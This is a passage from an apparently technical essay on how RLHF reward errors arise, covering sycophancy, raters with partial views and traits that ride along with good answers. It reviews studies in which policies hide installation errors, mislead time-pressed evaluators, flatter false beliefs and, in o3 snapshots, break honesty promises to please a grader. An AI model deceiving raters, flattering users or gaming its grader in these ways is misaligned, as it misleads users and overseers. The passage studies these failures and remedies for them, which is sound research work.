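The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(pressure × reward), which can be thought of as an answer's weight. Z is the average weight of all the answers. Since each answer either agrees or doesn't, the formula simplifies to:

change in agreement rate = p × (1 − p) × (average weight if agreeing − average weight if correcting) / Z

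Here p is the base policy's agreement rate. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry fitting gives the agreeing answer a score lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At a pressure of 5, an agreeing answer has a weight of exp(5 × 0.405), or 7.59, against 1 for a correction. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, Z is 0.2 × 7.59 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.32. The agreement rate then rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.59 − 1) / 2.32, or about 45 points, to 65%. If raters preferred corrections by the same margin, the rate would fall to 3%.

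Fresh feedback leaves the scores unchanged, as in the earlier flattery example, because raters still choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The outcome then depends on the starting policy.

| | Each round continues from the latest policy | Each round restarts from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 65% | 65% |
| After round 2 | 94% | 65% |
| After round 3 | 99% | 65% |

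Every round multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.59. When training continues from the latest policy, these increases compound. Restarting prevents the compounding, as it prevented repeated overoptimisation in the four-round simulation, but it can't bring the agreement rate below 65%. The table assumes that the KL penalty measures distance from each round's starting policy. If the penalty always measured distance from the original base policy, the exact solution would be 65% in both columns.

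Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training increases agreement with false beliefs slowly at first if the base policy almost never agrees with them. A policy that agrees with them 1% of the time would reach only 7% after one round, but a second round continuing from there would take it to 37%.

### Why unlimited labels reproduce the bias

Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias on a prompt with one number. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average over the answers the base policy writes. Only mixed pairs matter, because comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show how raters value agreement.

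They prove that this number equals the gap between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers, given unlimited labels, a fully flexible reward model and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these conditions, the best fit exactly matches how often raters prefer one answer to another, so the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of that preference, regardless of which answer is true. In the example above, another million labels would bring the agreeing answer's estimated lead closer to 0.405, when it should be negative.

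The average uses log-odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs but 1% of the time in the rest, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for correction.

This average predicts the effect of training only when the pressure is low. At high pressure, a few very high scores can outweigh a difference in averages. For example, suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so a pressure of 0.1 raises the agreement rate from 20% to 20.6%. A pressure of 1 lowers it to 4%, because training then strongly favours the excellent corrections. If the rare high scores belong to agreeing answers instead, high pressure can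 raise the agreement rate even when corrections have the higher average.

A refresh can also change the bias, because the average covers the current policy's responses. Raters may become more willing to choose corrections if the policy learns to phrase them kindly, or less willing if it learns to agree more persuasively. The constant 60% in the example is a simplification.

### Testing the prediction

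Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or asks whether the model is sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user's view and 64 after being told to be accurate. The researchers scored all 128 with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three reward models.

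They then applied best-of-n selection to a different policy, which had no such instructions. The policy's agreement rate rose with n on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The policy also agreed more often overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

These results support the link between reward and behaviour, but they don't show that raters caused the tilt towards agreement. A small reward model may be unable to distinguish true answers from false ones, a fitting error that a better model or more labels could reduce. The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, so the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone. In at least one prompt, where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, agreement was not clearly a mistake.

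Other evidence suggests that sycophancy mostly develops before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at every stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

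Rater bias may still have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that larger models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had themselves been through preference training. Their results are also compatible with the theory, because a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others can leave the average almost unchanged.

A reward that leaves sycophancy unchanged is also a problem for a developer trying to remove it. Sharma and colleagues observed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that a reward model strongly opposed to sycophancy should have trained it out. Some developers have since largely removed sycophancy by one means or another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on prompts designed to draw undeserved agreement, and the models gave it at rates ranging from 0.2% to 48%.

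### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

penalty = ln(average weight if agreeing / average weight if correcting) / pressure

If this comes out negative, no penalty is needed. In the 60% example, the penalty is ln(7.59) / 5, or 0.405, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and keeps the agreement rate at 20%. The paper proves that, of all policies that agree no more than the base policy, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of what else the policy learned from raters. But it does not bring agreement below 20%, so it would leave any sycophancy the base policy already had.

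Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity, and lowered the reward when it did. This made several open models less sycophantic.

Any such penalty needs a detector that reliably recognises beliefs users only imply and answers that endorse those beliefs by omission. Suppose the detector misses one in ten of the agreeing answers in the example. After one round with the same penalty, the agreement rate rises from 20% to 29%, and after a second round that continues from the first, it reaches 62%. All of the increase comes from kinds of agreement that the detector misses.

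Fresh labels can't fix the raters' bias, but they can help, because people who like agreement may still be able to recognise it. The developer can collect the policy's latest answers, ask people to mark the ones that endorse a false claim, and retrain the detector on their labels.

A second difficulty is that agreeing with the user is often correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested recent reward models on prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer. Every model favoured agreement more than 24% of the time, and one did so 63% of the time. Adjusting the models' internal activity along a single direction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A detector that identifies agreement without checking whether the user is right would have the same weakness.

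### Changing the raters or their conditions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people tend to prefer answers that share their own mistakes. Suppose 80% of people who hold a false belief prefer an answer that agrees with it, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the believers who wrote the prompts also judge the answers, training at a pressure of 5 raises the rate of agreement from 20% to above 99%. If independent raters judge instead, and one in five of them shares the belief, they prefer agreement 40% of the time, and training lowers the rate from 20% to 3%.

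In Chatbot Arena, users judge answers to their own prompts. The large margin for false moral claims there fits this conjecture but does not test it, because the data sets differ in many other ways. Independent raters, such as Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers, are not a complete solution, because they may prefer the answer that sounds more supportive of the user even if they don't share the user's belief.

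Developers can also look for biased labels in the data they already have. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each label makes a reward model worse at predicting a small set of trusted comparisons. In a test with 171 trusted comparisons, they altered about 4% of 15,000 labels to favour sycophantic responses. The method ranked an altered label as more suspicious than an unaltered one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

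Min and colleagues used the method to look for a preference for long answers in Anthropic's original data. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. Such an audit depends on the trusted comparisons, which have to come from someone who does not share the bias.

Raters' working conditions may also bias their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The validating answer's score is then only 0.12 higher, but at a pressure of 5 that is enough to raise a base rate of 20% to 31%.

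Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift. It might not even make estimates of the shift much more precise, because raters who work together may drift in the same direction. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. Their labels provide only about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

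The proposed audit checks whether raters' preferences drift during a work session or after many distressing prompts, controlling for changes in topic, instructions and model version. If preferences stay stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis becomes less likely. The paper presents it only as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and only developers and their vendors have the records needed for the strongest test. If the hypothesis is right, shorter sessions or a different mix of prompts could help more than another round of labelling.

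### AI judges and written rules

AI judges do not tire as human raters do, but the instructions developers give them can introduce a bias towards agreement. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

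The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a model agree inappropriately, and wrote two rubrics for each, one that favoured the value and one that favoured its opposite. They then trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the model trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained to favour its opposite.

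The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, even though the judge gave fresh feedback on the current policy's answers at every step. But the effect was small, and the researchers had looked for values that would produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased agreement and others reduced it.

An advantage of a written rule is that developers can read and change it. Sharma and colleagues made a comparable change to Claude 2's reward model without collecting any labels. They added an exchange to the start of each conversation it scored, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. When the reward model picked the best of up to 4,096 answers from a policy instructed to be sycophantic, this addition led to more truthful choices, though still far fewer than a perfect judge would have made. On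 the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge, which also had to choose from the policy's answers.

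## Answers that raters cannot check

Raters who want the right answer will still reward a wrong one if they can't tell the two apart. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about the same project as the Atari experiments, describes an early case in which raters watched video of a simulated robot being trained to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object.

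The training method kept collecting new comparisons as behaviour changed. This had helped the Pong agents, whose new clips sometimes showed them scoring. But new clips of the robot were as misleading as the old ones, because from a single camera, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. Raters therefore had no basis for rating the real grasp higher, however many clips they watched.

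OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. The lines gave raters better information for each judgement, which collecting more judgements could not have done.

This kind of mistake is part of the target error, because unlimited labels from the same view would reproduce it. But it needs a different remedy from raters' preference for agreement. Raters who enjoy agreement may reward it even when they have all the facts. The robot's raters presumably wanted a real grasp and only needed to see whether the robot had achieved one.

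### Judging an installation by its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. In its model, a rater forms a belief about the hidden part and judges each result by its expected value under that belief. The paper proves that even with unlimited comparisons, training then favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater, which may not be the policy that does the best work. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

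In one example, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log, and the agent can suppress error messages.

Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 5 points, a failure with an error message −3, and not trying 0. A failure with the message suppressed is worth −4, because the user doesn't find out about it. If the log contains no message about the package, the agent either hid a failure or never tried, and raters put the chance of a hidden failure at 25%. They therefore value such a log at 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.

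| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and logs errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Raters favor hiding errors over logging them when they can't see what was hidden, even though logging is better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would prefer a silent log to an error message 88% of the time. If they knew that the silent log concealed a failure, they would prefer the error message 73% of the time.

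Training on these judgements produces a policy that always hides errors, so every silent log in the next batch conceals a failed installation. Raters can't see this and still think a silent log has a 25% chance of hiding a failure. When they compare a new silent log with an older error message, they choose the silent log 88% of the time, as before. The reward model already predicts that rate, so the fresh feedback doesn't change it.

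Suppose that inspecting the machine costs ten times as much as reading the log. For the price of 1,000 ordinary comparisons, a developer can buy 100 in which the rater knows what happened. Raters prefer the error message in about 73 of these, with a standard error of 4.4 points, which is easily enough to establish the correct ranking. A million ordinary comparisons would still produce the wrong ranking. Lang and colleagues mention combining expensive full views with cheap partial ones as a possible remedy.

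Raters with a partial view can also give correct feedback if they know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In the example, raters need only put the chance of a hidden failure above 75% to judge a silent log worse than an error message. A developer could inspect a few silent installations and tell the raters how many had failed, while the raters continued to read only logs.

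Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example from the paper, a successful installation leaves no message by default. Raters who suspect that silence means the agent did nothing will reward it for turning on long, detailed logs that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they use *deceptive inflation* for making results look better than they are. They prove that the best-looking policy does at least one of the two if it is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best.

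The researchers also tried to correct for raters' beliefs during training. In four versions of the two examples, they gave the learner the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Ordinary training failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three, one of them by luck according to the paper. In the fourth, the learner could not work out from the rater's judgements how bad it was to suppress errors, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed them. Developers would also have to estimate what real raters believe, which is harder than looking it up in a simulation.

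### Convincing answers under time pressure

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged two policies' answers before and after training. Each policy had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

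The researchers needed tasks with known answers. For the passages, three to five people had determined the correct answer with no time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed its tests, which averaged 34 per program. The evaluators had less information and limited time. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

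Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering policy. One used a reward model fitted to untimed human judgments of arguments, and the other used a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. This rule agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other.

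| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judges | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only the problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase.

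Extrapolation error alone would not produce this pattern, because the evaluators would have rejected answers that only the reward model overrated. Some of what the policy learned from the reward also persuaded people who had never supplied labels for it. Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the problem was the original reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

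The evaluators tried at least as hard after the policy was trained. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the task, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. The programming figures are the weaker evidence because they come from ten students and only just reach statistical significance.

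The experiment stopped before collecting fresh feedback, but the table suggests what would have happened. Evaluators approved about two-thirds of the trained policy's wrong answers to questions. A reward model refitted to those verdicts would learn that most of these wrong answers were good, which is enough to reverse a ranking. Evaluators still rejected 52% of the wrong programs, down from 70% before training, so new labels for programs would have carried some useful information, but less than before.

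### Policies that aim at the grader

Training reinforces whatever answers raters accept, so it can produce convincing wrong answers even if the policy doesn't know it is being judged. More capable models may also learn what a grader is and act on what they think it rewards, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

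To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

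They applied this to early and late snapshots from one capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

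The early result is harder to interpret because both sets of documents made that snapshot much more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had its own effect. But the trend also appeared in tests of coding style, where honesty played no part. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots increasingly followed the grader over users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied.

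The experiment concerned beliefs about automated graders, so it doesn't show that o3 had learned to deceive human raters, but it is relevant to how much fresh feedback from better-informed raters can achieve. When a new tool lets raters catch a certain kind of error, their new labels give a reward-seeking policy a reason to stop making it. On answers that raters still can't check, the policy has the same incentive as before. A policy that aimed at correctness would have earned the same labels as the reward-seeking one, so the fresh feedback can't favour it.

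For this reason, Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training examples, the usual remedy when a policy has learned the wrong goal, would be enough. For the same reason, good results on checkable tasks are weaker evidence about uncheckable ones than they appear.

### What help for raters has gained

The white lines worked because the robot's raters lacked one piece of information. Harder tasks rarely have such a simple fix. The students in the programming experiment could run the code, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after training.

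More time should help evaluators, and the correct choices in the passage task came from people who had no time limit. But one of the two reward models was also trained on judgments made without a time limit, and the policy trained on it misled the three-minute evaluators about as much as the other policy did. The reward model may have predicted the untimed judges' choices imperfectly, leaving errors for the policy to exploit. Wen and colleagues did not test whether evaluators with more time would have caught the trained policy's mistakes.

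Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. In earlier work, it had identified the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained policy. Other researchers have given raters critiques written by AI, generated test cases, or arranged debates between models. Wen and colleagues point out that most evaluations of these methods did not include subtle, misleading errors.

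In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested another kind of help, letting raters talk to each other. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody can look up whether a proposal is good, and carrying out the research could take months. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured the quality of a judgement by how often it matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

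| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

The paper reports an improvement from 53% to 68%, but this compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Discussion slightly lowered overall agreement. Even among confident judgements, the rise of nine points is only a little larger than its standard error, since there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Discussion did add information by letting some raters discover that they had misread a proposal.

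A reader of *TASTE* objected that the raters had only about ten minutes per proposal. The schedule did allow only six minutes for solo reading and four for discussion, so the results may understate what experts can do with enough time.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the raters watching the robot hand could all have agreed and been wrong. Keeping only confident labels is similarly risky when a policy has trained against people's judgements. In the passage task, evaluators were fully confident in more of the wrong answers after the policy was trained, so a confidence filter would have kept some of the worst labels. The proposals in TASTE came from a model that had not trained against its raters, so the raters' confidence is a safer guide there.

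### Whether newer AI judges do better

Baig and colleagues tested whether replacing human raters with a more capable AI judge could overcome the raters' limits. From researchers' confident judgements, made after discussion, they kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. They estimate that other experienced researchers would match the original researcher's choices 77% of the time.

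The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. All the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5, which came out later, and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of individual models means little. But there is no sign that judgement on this task has improved along with general ability.

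Only Fable 5 improved consistently with extra thinking time. It rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and gained as much when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

Some of the judges' mistakes were systematic. Judges were told not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question about a research problem, but the models often did, which mattered most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, well below chance.

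The model judges' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues hid the question from them.

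## A trait that comes with good answers

A reward model can learn to reward an unwanted trait even if raters judge every answer correctly and don't favor the trait. This can happen when the policy's better answers have the trait more often than its worse ones. Comparisons record which answer raters preferred but not why, so the reward model may attribute some of the effect of quality to the trait.

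In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built an extreme case. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model so that, on some prompts, it wrote two kinds of answer about equally often. One kind was accurate and safe but kept using the word "AI", whatever the topic. The other was poor or harmful and usually left the word out. Over a normal mix of prompts, 19.4% of the model's answers contained "AI".

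They then applied standard RLHF. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI". In 0.12%, or about six pairs, only the rejected answer did. Twenty people who picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

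When the judge compared two answers with similar content, only one of which contained the word, it preferred the one without it in 79.4% of cases. But the reward model fitted to the judge's rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs. After the policy was trained against this reward model, nearly all of its answers contained the word. They were also much better, because the word and quality had been correlated.

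Unlimited comparisons of every possible answer would remove this mistake, so by the earlier definitions it is a fitting error. But a refresh adds only comparisons of answers the policy writes.

### Four refreshes

Hahm and colleagues then refreshed the reward model four times. Each time, they took the best policy from the previous round, collected rankings of its answers to 2,560 new prompts, and added the new pairs to the old ones. They fitted a new reward model and trained again from the original policy.

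The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. In the earlier four-round simulation, by contrast, refreshes improved quality.

The composition of the data helps explain both changes. These counts are approximate, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

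| Round | All pairs | Word only in preferred answer | Word only in rejected answer | Word in both | Word in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 2,110 | Under 10 | 160 | 2,840 |
| 2 | 7,680 | 2,190 | Under 10 | 2,640 | 2,840 |
| 3 | 10,240 | 2,300 | Under 10 | 5,090 | 2,840 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 2,340 | Under 10 | 7,600 | 2,840 |
| 5 | 15,360 | 2,590 | Under 10 | 9,910 | 2,850 |

About 95% of the added pairs had the word in both answers, because the policies that wrote them used it almost every time. These pairs can't show how much the word should add to an answer's score, since a bonus for it raises both scores equally. Pairs in which an answer with the word lost to one without it could have contradicted the bonus, but there were only a handful of them throughout.

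Hahm and colleagues attribute the slowdown to dilution. Pairs with the word only in the preferred answer fell from 41% of the data to 17%, so the reward model presumably learned a weaker bonus for the word. These pairs were also the main evidence that the original policy's good answers beat its poor ones, so their smaller share would explain the loss of quality. Another possible cause is that the judge disliked the word. Among answers that all contained it, those with fewer mentions may have won more often, and the reward model may have extended that pattern to favor answers with none.

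### The missing comparisons

A simplified example with invented scores shows what the refreshes lacked. Suppose raters score a good answer three points higher than a poor one and subtract one point if an answer has the trait. Answers can be good or poor, with or without the trait, but the policy writes only two of these four kinds.

| | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the trait | Score 2, half of all answers | Score −1, never written |
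| Without the trait | Score 3, never written | Score 0, half of all answers |

The only informative comparison is between a good answer with the trait and a poor one without it. Raters prefer the good one 88% of the time, which means it leads by two points. Any reward model whose points for quality and for the trait add up to two predicts this rate, whether it gives one point to each or both points to the trait. Collecting more of these comparisons would not show which split is right.

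Any comparison that could separate the effect of the trait from the effect of quality must include a kind of answer the data lacks, either a good answer without the trait or a poor answer with it. Comparing two equally good answers, only one of which has the trait, would show the trait's effect, and comparing a good and a poor answer that both have the trait would show the effect of quality.

After training, the policy writes only good answers with the trait, so fresh feedback compares these with each other and still includes no good answers without the trait or bad answers with it. Fresh feedback corrects the learned reward's error only if the new policy writes some answers of either missing kind.

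Training sometimes separates the trait from good answers on its own. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot to feed a person. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the reward model predicted 97.6% of new ones correctly. The policy trained on it moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it, and succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

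Fresh feedback should correct the robot's reward, because new clips would show a spoon behind the head and no food in the mouth. In the earlier length example, padded answers revealed the reward's error in the same way. But the word "AI" kept appearing in good answers throughout training, so there was never similar evidence against rewarding it.

### Matched pairs as a remedy

Developers can fill the empty cells by rewriting an answer so that only the trait changes, then asking raters which version is better. In the example, raters would prefer the version without the trait 73% of the time, while a reward model that adds a point for the trait would predict 27%. Fifty matched pairs would be enough to detect the error.

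Some methods label matched pairs as ties without using raters. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trained policies on such ties with DPO. Their theory, which assumes a simple class of policies, implies that more comparisons from the same source do not remove reliance on the trait, while ties reduce it. A tie's correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the lead in implied reward that the policy gives one version. A lead of 3 therefore produces a correction 18 times as strong as a lead of 0.1.

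In their tests, which included language models, choosing ties with large gaps in implied reward took fewer pairs than random choice to achieve about the same reduction. Choosing pairs by this gap had worked poorly in one of the active learning experiments, probably because many labels only confirmed the gap, whereas a tie label always contradicts it.

Constructed pairs can overcorrect a reward model if their labels always count against the trait. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote rejected answers to add a trait and paired them with preferred answers that lacked it (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*). These pairs supply a missing comparison, but the trait loses in every one. Reward models retrained on them disagreed with the majority of human raters in 32.5% of test cases, down from 39.4%. The improvement came mainly from jargon and vague answers. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%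 for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two traits the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Letting raters judge the matched pairs would reduce the risk of such overcorrection.

Rewriting can also change more than the trait. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a language model rewrote a text so that it no longer began with a vowel, and also corrected its typos. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When the model rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the whole gain came from correcting the typos. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, instead of with the original, avoids this error.

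The most serious limitation is that developers have to know which trait to change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie, since neither helps answer it. Hahm and colleagues tested a related method that uses preferred answers to other prompts as the losing answers. With this method, the share of pairs in which only the losing answer had the word rose from 0.12% to 4.11%.

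With that method, the policy used the word in at most 67% of its answers, but its win rate over the original reached only 70%. With another reward model, the word spread to every answer and the win rate passed 90%. The borrowed answers lose because they are off topic, so a reward model can learn to ignore the trait in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

Asking raters for their reasons addresses the problem more directly, because it records why they preferred an answer. Raters of the "AI" answers would presumably have mentioned accuracy or safety rather than the word "AI". *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) suggests collecting reasons to find out what raters were trying to achieve. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses reasons to separate causes from coincidences in robot tasks,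 and reports that the method still worked when 75% of the reasons were missing.

### When the reward is right

Even a corrected reward model may not remove the trait. Hahm and colleagues selected answers from their policy using four public reward models that had not been trained on its comparisons. In matched pairs, all four scored the version without the word higher 70% to 87% of the time. Yet the word became more common in the selected answers as the best was chosen from larger samples.

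In matched pairs, one of the four, Skywork-Reward, scored the version containing the word an average of 4.5 points lower. Among the policy's answers, it scored those containing the word 31 points higher than those without it, because they were much better. The best answer available usually contained the word.

The example in the four-cell table behaves the same way. Training on the raters' true scores at a pressure of 1 raises the trait from 50% of answers to 88%, because all of the policy's good answers have the trait. Now suppose 1% of its answers are good and lack the trait, and the rest are split evenly between the two common kinds. The trait still rises to 84% at a pressure of 1, but falls to 25% at a pressure of 5.

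Developers therefore need good answers that lack the trait in both the reward model's data and the policy's output. They could fine-tune the policy on matched rewrites before the next round. The project page for *Alignment Tampering* similarly concludes that changing the reward model alone is probably not enough.

Restarting from the original policy also matters. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that a covariance formula like the earlier one for sycophancy describes how any trait changes in a training step. If every answer has the trait, the covariance is zero. Continuing to train from that policy could not remove the trait by reweighting its answers, however accurate the reward.

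### How common the problem is

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect arises in ordinary training. They built a very strong link between the word and the winning answer. When only one answer in a pair had the word, that answer won 99.7% of the time. Pairing the best of four answers with the worst probably also exaggerated the imbalance.

The link between a trait and the preferred answer seems much weaker in ordinary data than in the built case. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train popular open reward models. When only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. About a third of the answers with lists therefore lost, and the built case had no comparisons of this kind. They give a reward model some evidence for separating lists from quality, and more labels should help.

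But reward models can still exaggerate a weak correlation. In matched pairs covering five traits, the traits' average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy reward models lose when two wanted qualities, truthfulness and following instructions, tend to occur together in the training data. They varied the correlation between the two in training, then tested the models on answers where it was negative. Accuracy on those answers fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. On new comparisons like the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a standard test would barely have shown the problem. The natural correlation in the data set they used is 0.63.

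Weaker versions of the constructed case gave similar results. When Hahm and colleagues made the answers with "AI" only slightly better than the others, selecting the best of 16 raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When quality was about equal, the share did not rise. In another test, they mixed pairs that favoured the word into ordinary preference data, and a mixture with 5% such pairs was enough to amplify it. In two other models, where the word was not linked to quality, training on the original biased comparisons raised its share less, from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

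ChatGPT's creature words, discussed later, are a related case from a deployed product.

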